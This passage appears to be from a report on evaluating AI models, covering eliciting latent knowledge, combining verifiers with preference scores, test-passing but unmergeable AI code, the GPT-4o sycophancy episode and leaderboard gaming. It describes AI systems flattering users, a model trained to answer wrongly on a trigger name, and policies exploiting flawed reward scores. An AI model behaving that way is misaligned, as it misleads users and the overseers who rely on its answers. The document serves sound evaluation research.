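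Christiano and colleagues agree that labels can be improved by giving people more time, better instruments or AI assistants, including critics and debaters. Each case that people learn to judge correctly can become a training example that exposes a reporter simulating their earlier judgments. But a reporter could instead simulate people who have this help. Unless the help uncovers everything the system knows, that reporter will still differ in some cases from one that reports what the system knows, and no label will distinguish them.

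Other proposals try to make training favor the translator without new labels. One penalizes complexity, because reporting a fact the system already represents should be simpler than modelling a human observer. Another penalizes computation, because the simulator has to redo the observer's reasoning, while the translator can read off a result. The report gives possible counterexamples to both. If the system represents the world in terms very unlike ours, translating those terms may be more complicated than simulating a person, and a system that predicts people well may already contain most of a simulator. In 2022 the Center held a contest for better ideas and awarded prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received, but none solved the problem.

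That standard is deliberately strict, because a proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it would break. Real training may not produce such a case, and some experiments give grounds for hope. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained GPT-4 on error-prone labels from a much weaker model. GPT-4 consistently did better than those labels on language tasks, so it hadn't simply learned to copy the weaker model's mistakes. The researchers warned that a strong model might find human errors easier to imitate than those of a small model.

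Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the idea more directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier, trained on the models' internal activations for questions without the name, could still often distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the name appeared. On questions harder than those in its training set, it closed 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful conditions. The models had presumably learned the right answers before being trained to give wrong ones, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find.

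Developers can run a modest version of this test on questions whose answers can eventually be established. They can train a scorer only on answers that raters judged accurately, then test it on answers that a proof checker, an experiment or a later event has shown the raters misjudged. If its scores match the raters' judgments, the scorer is behaving like a human simulator. If they match the facts, it has passed a useful test, but developers must still extrapolate to predict its behavior on questions that nobody can ever settle.

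## Combining correctness checks with preference scores

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that people will want any answer that passes the check. A correct proof may be unreadable, and a program may give the right output but be so untidy that nobody can safely change it later. Open-source software offers the best measurements of this gap because each project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change (add it to the project's code), and passing the tests is only one of the things they look for.

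### Code that passes its tests

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had already done the same work, so METR could run the developers' tests on the model's code. The code passed in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge.

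Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, which is too few to give a reliable rate. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly even though it had passed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that tasks in the whole set had originally taken.

METR later published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. They weren't told which fixes were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some of their rejections reflect strictness or chance.

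Averaged over five models, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR then divided the maintainers' figure by 0.68 to allow for their strictness, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

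Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so they shouldn't have passed the tests. Better tests would close that part of the gap, but not the part that comes from style. The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue.

The choice of standard also changes how capable a model appears. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if the tests determine success, but about 8 minutes if the maintainers' decisions do. Both estimates involve some extrapolation, and the models had only one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected fix.

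Newer models do better, but some of their working code is still not what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers wrote the grading criteria for their own projects. One task was to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, so no test of it could have found the fault. The solution still failed, because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

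Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the benchmark from October. A solution gets zero if it fails any mandatory criterion and otherwise gets a weighted share of all the points, so at least 45.5% of the model's attempts must have met every mandatory criterion. Cognition sells its own coding agent, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page also takes its results for the previous version from Cognition's leaderboard.

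A maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that a change is correct either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI coding agents and 5,044 by humans from the same projects and period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, though people may have given agents different kinds of work. Tests and reviewers each miss things, so it makes sense to use both.

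### A sum or a gate

The obvious way to use two signals is to add them. Take two answers to one question:

| Answer | Preference score | Correctness check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polished and wrong | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher. Its preference lead of 1.3 is not unusual, since under the Bradley–Terry formula it means about 79% of people would choose that answer. The correct answer scores higher only if the check's weight is more than 1.3 times the preference score's weight.

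A weight that fixes this pair may fail on the next one. Suppose that only one of 100 answers is correct, and that preference scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 regardless of correctness. The highest-scoring wrong answer will then score about 2.5 points more than the correct one on average. The weight also depends on the preference model's units, so a developer who switches to a model whose scores are twice as spread out has to double the weight.

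A gate avoids the problem by discarding every answer that fails the check and picking the one with the highest preference score from the rest. In the example, it picks the plain correct answer however polished the other one is. But if the check wrongly accepts the polished answer, the gate returns it, and if the check rejects both, the gate returns nothing.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on 750 answers to mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The last three columns apply those error rates to the two answers above, assuming the errors are independent.

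| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gate returns the correct answer | Gate returns the wrong answer | Gate returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL's basic matcher | 10.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 0.3% | 90% |
| Math-Verify, as set up in VERL | 68.4% | 0% | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 46% | 6% | 47% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 49% | 46% | 4% |

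The basic matcher hardly ever accepts a wrong answer, but using it as a gate would discard nine in ten correct answers. Sampling more answers helps only if the matcher doesn't reject them all for the same reason, such as how the policy writes sets or lists.

The developer must therefore decide in advance what to do when no answer passes. Falling back on the preference score would return the polished wrong answer, and with the basic matcher this would happen about 90% of the time. It is safer to abstain or to send the rejected answers to a second, more flexible check.

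Developers who use a gate as a training reward often set the reward of every rejected answer to zero and leave the other scores unchanged. But preference scores have no natural zero, so a correct answer might score −0.4 and earn less than a wrong one. To prevent this, the developer has to shift or rescale the scores so that every accepted answer earns more than any rejected one.

### Adding checks to a preference model

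Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tried a sum in practice. Their system starts with the score from ArmoRM, a preference model, and adds the results of up to two checks. For factual accuracy, a language model finds the claims on which two answers differ and judges them against evidence. For instructions such as a length limit, it writes and runs a short program that tests whether the answer complies. Another component, the router, reads the request and decides which checks apply. The formula is

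r(x, y) = λ × preference score + Σ wᵢ × checkᵢ,

and Peng and colleagues set λ and every wᵢ to 1.

The table gives accuracy at picking the better of two answers, with GPT-4o mini doing the checking. It covers the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, a test of instruction-following that Peng and colleagues built.

| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
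| ArmoRM alone | 55.7 | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM plus GPT-4o mini's direct ratings | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| ArmoRM plus the checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |

The second row shows that adding another model's opinion was not enough. Most of the gain came from breaking the judgment into specific checks. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is better presented, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%.

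The factual check was less independent than the word "verifiable" implies. In the version in the table, the evidence came from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, which makes the check closer to an LLM judge without a reference answer than to a lookup. When the system used a search engine instead, its JudgeBench score fell from 68.2% to 60.7%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material.

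Equal weights are also safe only while ArmoRM's scores differ by less than the check scores do. The same formula could fail like the worked example if the preference model's scores were more spread out.

Peng and colleagues then used the scores to train Zephyr-7B, a small language model. They sampled eight answers from the model for each request and used the highest- and lowest-scored as a training pair for DPO. Smaller open models did the checking in this experiment.

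| Who chose the training pairs | TriviaQA (facts) | IFEval (instructions) | MT-Bench (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM alone | 51.6 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM plus the checks | 55.3 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Training on preference alone improved the model's general rating but lowered its score on factual questions by about three points. Adding the correctness checks prevented that loss without lowering the rating. The two training methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the difference in factual accuracy.

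### Ranking within the correct and incorrect groups

Tao and colleagues, whose error rates appear above, designed a reward that keeps the order set by the check and uses a second score only for finer distinctions. They first divide a policy's answers to a question into those that the verifier accepts and those that it rejects. Within each group, they rescale the second score to a narrow range, centered on 1 for accepted answers and on 0 for rejected ones. With a range of 0.05 either way, four answers would get these rewards:

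| Answer | Preference score | Check | Equal-weight sum | Reward within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| Plain and correct | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Polished and wrong | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Plain and wrong | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

For choosing a single answer, this is equivalent to a gate that falls back on preference when no answer passes, or to a sum with a very large weight on the check. In training, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If the verifier gives every answer in a group the same verdict, the verdicts provide no training signal for GRPO, but the finer preference scores still do.

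That signal helps when some of the rejected answers are correct or nearly so. If all of them are wrong, it trains the policy to write wrong answers that score well. Standard GRPO would make this worse because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which enlarges small differences in a group where every answer failed.

In their main experiment, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard for a program to check. They used Math-Verify as the verifier and AceMath-7B-RM for the second score. The table shows the model's average test scores. Before this training, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the others.

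| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

The combination came first in every row. The third row also shows that training on a check with many false negatives can make a model worse. With the verifier alone, the model ended slightly below its starting score on easy-to-check tests. Adding the reward model recovered the loss, but the result was only 1.7 points better than with the reward model alone.

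Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, as one would expect if the verifier had rejected many good answers. Using a reward model ten times as large did not clearly improve results. Tao and colleagues also report that simply blending the two scores made training less stable.

Tao and colleagues note that most reward models for mathematics learn from problems with checkable answers, so AceMath-7B-RM is probably closer to a learned verifier than to a model of what people like. The experiment therefore supports adding a graded score to a strict check, but it provides less evidence about human preference than the method's description suggests. Finding out whether human preference is a useful tie-breaker would require repeating the experiment with a true preference model.

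*Right in the Right Way* (2026) replaces the preference score with a measure of how closely an answer resembles human work. It trains a second model to distinguish the policy's answers from human examples, and rewards the policy for answers that pass the verifier and are hard to tell from human ones. The second model keeps learning during training, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same errors, as it can with a frozen preference model.

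### Separate rewards for separate kinds of prompt

A developer can also avoid combining the scores by using a verifier for requests with checkable answers and a preference model for the rest. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for a model that handles text and images. It also describes some checks added to the preference score for open-ended requests. An answer that cites an invented source gets a reward of zero, and one that expresses unjustified certainty loses points. A program can sometimes check part of an answer, such as a link, even when it can't verify the whole answer.

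The weak point is deciding which reward applies. A version of Peng and colleagues' system that ran on Llama 3 8B scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, little better than guessing, when its router chose the checks. It scored 73.1% when the researchers chose the factual check themselves. Many requests also need both rewards. Someone who asks for a clear explanation of a calculation wants the right number and a readable account of it, so using only one reward would neglect half of the request.

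RLHF turns people's preferences into a reward, and to some extent developers do use that reward to train models to reason about any subject. For example, DeepSeek gave R1 a second round of reinforcement learning that used preference scores as the reward for general requests but continued to use rules for reasoning problems.

One reason to start with mathematics and code is that the signal there is less noisy. Another is that training can over-optimize preference scores, and more reasoning before each answer does not prevent this. Preference training can still be used for short stories or dinner invitations, where readers' reactions are much of what the developer wants to improve.

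### What to report

A single combined score can't show which signal changed. A policy that is right 90% of the time and wins half of its preference comparisons has the same average, 70%, as one that is right 60% of the time and wins 80%. Anyone who publishes or buys a combined scorer should therefore ask for the following:

- Separate results: correctness and preference on the same answers, including how often the preferred answer was the wrong one.
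- The source of the labels: who or what decided them, and under what instructions and conditions.
- Measured errors: the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers, the share of answers with no verdict, and the number of questions behind each figure. For a preference model, the equivalent is how often it predicts new choices by the same kind of rater.
- The rule for combining them: the weights or thresholds, how the system assigns a request to a reward, and what it does when no answer passes.
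- A human baseline: how often the same reviewers accept work that others have already approved. Without the 68% for human fixes, METR's first gap of 34.9 points would have looked like the models' fault alone.
- Results on planted cases: whether the complete scorer handles answers of known quality. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, required the grader for each of 100 coding tasks to give the reference solution full marks and an unchanged project zero. Nearly half of the graders also had to classify alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions correctly.

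## Products and leaderboards where approval was taken for quality

Once a product is in use, its developer gets a steady supply of approval data, such as thumbs-up clicks, votes and return visits, but much less information about whether the answers are correct. The developer may therefore be tempted to treat approval as a measure of overall quality. Two cases from April 2025 show what can happen as a result.

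### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's own description, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

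OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to a focus on "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the review before launch in much more detail.

In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user who clicks thumbs-up may have had no way to check the answer.

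Adding a signal to training can change which replies it favors, even when the existing signals stay the same. If user feedback has enough weight, a flattering reply gets a higher total score than a frank one that the original signals still rank higher. Similarly, adding a preference score to a correctness check can put a polished wrong answer first.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

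The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A good result showed that users liked the model, which the signal had trained it to achieve.

OpenAI stated these facts about its process without hedging but was more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. It believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no experiment that removed the changes one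 at a time, and no figure for how much more often the model endorsed false claims. Approval therefore clearly misled the people who decided to launch, but the claim that thumbs-up data made the model sycophantic is plausible but unproven.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to try some models with volunteers first and to announce even subtle updates.

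The first account also includes a promise to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would do less about wrong answers that users never discover, because they stay satisfied.

### Second place and thirty-second place

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, three weeks before the GPT-4o update. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claims a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for one of them, Maverick, and cites a score of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena). An "experimental chat version" earned that score and ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

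Arena wrote in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and tightened its rules. The experimental version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoji. Adjusting for length and formatting moved it from second to fifth. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, also adjusted for emoji and tone, and the model again lost ground. It also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

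The model's 32nd place is not a reliable measure of its quality. At that time an older Qwen 2.5 model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many of the score differences were marginal. Maverick was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an index of standard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index of capabilities. We also can't tell from the votes whether the experimental version was any less accurate than the released one. But anyone who picked Maverick because it ranked second got a model that voters liked much less.

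### Choosing among private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and it raises scores in two ways. One is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, but picking the highest of several noisy scores still inflates the result. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points per score, so the best of 27 identical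 copies would score about 22 points too high on average. On Arena's scale, that would make a model appear to win 53% of comparisons with an equally good model, instead of 50%.

LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect shrinks as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains based on a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the luck effect.

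Testing many versions also raises a developer's score because versions really differ in how much voters like them, and new votes don't remove that difference. LMArena considers it "a good thing" that testing helps developers find their best models, but it finds the version that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate. Willison also complained that Arena's first response to the paper ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly drop the low scorers.

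LMArena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and were open to every developer. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on MMLU, a general knowledge test with an answer key, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

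| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objected that GPT-4o's verdicts aren't human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself. The model may also have improved at things MMLU doesn't test, such as writing code. Even so, the win rate doubled with no improvement in general knowledge, and a developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed this.

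### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena's answer to the influence of style has been to estimate it and take it out of the ranking. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖzₖ).

Here β is a model's strength, each zₖ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and γₖ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, z depends on the difference divided by the total, so a 20-token difference matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The adjusted ranking uses only β. Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude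 3.5 Sonnet rose.

β still reflects everything else that voters like, including correct answers but also flattery and made-up claims that sound plausible. The adjustment can also remove too much, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers sometimes evaluate such corrections by whether they bring one preference measure closer to another. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an automatic judge's bias toward long answers, which raised the judge's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This makes the judge more useful for predicting Arena votes, but it isn't evidence of greater accuracy.

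Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, ran the more useful test, comparing rankings with capability benchmarks before and after adjustment. They analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, where Zilinskas works. Their fullest statistical model covers 116 language models and adjusts for formatting, length and features of the language such as readability. In that model, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise its chance in an even contest from 50% to about 53%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17% and greater length by 8%.

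These effects are modest, but many models have similar scores, so the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 by at least ten places. The table shows the rank correlations between each version of the ranking and four of the seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
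| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the agreement slightly on all seven benchmarks. The full adjustment lowered it on six and raised it on Aider Polyglot. The differences are all within the margin of error, so the study doesn't show that adjustment makes the ranking worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that removing the effect of style reveals capability.

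One explanation is that better models also tend to format their answers better, so the adjustment removes part of what makes them good. Another is that style does sway voters, but the benchmarks cover too few models to show the benefit of removing its effect. Zilinskas and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart from votes alone, but an arena could do so by showing voters the same answer with and without formatting. Until then, they recommend publishing the rankings both with and without the adjustment.

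On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The study could not match either model with the Epoch index, so the index can't be used to check their new positions, though many people would find the adjusted order more believable. For two models that the study could match, the adjustment moved the ranking further from the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155 on the index and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140, but Flash ranked 10 places above Pro in the raw votes and 15 places above it after adjustment.

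The correlations of about 0.7 still mean that, across models of very different ability, the ones voters prefer are usually more capable. But when two models are only a few places apart, the ranking is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

### Who is making the mistake?

A reasonable defense of arenas is that they are openly designed to measure preference. LMArena described its leaderboard as reflecting "millions of fresh, real human preferences", and Compar:IA presents its own in similar terms. Preferences matter for a product people have to use every day. On this view, readers are at fault if they treat a high rank as proof of accuracy.

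The defense applies better to Compar:IA than to Arena. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena gave its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation of models" and wrote that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. A reader could easily take that as a claim about more than preference. Developers encourage the same reading. Meta, for example, cited an Arena score to support a claim about performance, although it disclosed that the score came from an experimental version.

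A leaderboard rank measures preference only among the people who voted and only for the requests they made. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors tend to be developers and that Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. A company that wants a model for summarizing long contracts would learn more from a small test on its own contracts than from the rank.

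### Signs to monitor

In a product already in use, the most general warning of the same confusion is that approval rises while accuracy on held-out questions stays flat, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models against flawed scores. The questions should resemble what users ask, have trustworthy answers and stay out of training. With 1,000 questions, if a new version's answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 10% of them, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about two percentage points either way.

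Approval also has to be measured against a fixed reference, because users' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes comparing models that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the wins didn't change. A model could therefore get better at pleasing people while its thumbs-up rate stays steady. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing each new version with an unchanged old one during the same weeks.

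A rise in agreement with false statements is a more specific sign, and the one that OpenAI had no launch test for. The test should also include true statements, since a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise look ideal. Suppose an update raises a model's agreement with users' true claims from 90% to 95%, and with their false claims from 10% to 30%. Users will probably find the new version more supportive, but the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 80 points to 65, so the model's agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true. Some of the tests should use long conversations with memory turned on, because OpenAI saw memory make the problem worse in some cases.

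Longer answers are a warning sign if they don't come with fewer errors. If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors. If the next version makes 30 claims, it contains three, and people may still prefer it. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Developers should track errors per answer as well as per claim.

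Confidence needs a similar check. The developer can measure what share of the wrong answers expressed any doubt. If that share falls while the number of wrong answers stays the same, the model is no more accurate than before, and fewer of its errors come with a warning to the user.
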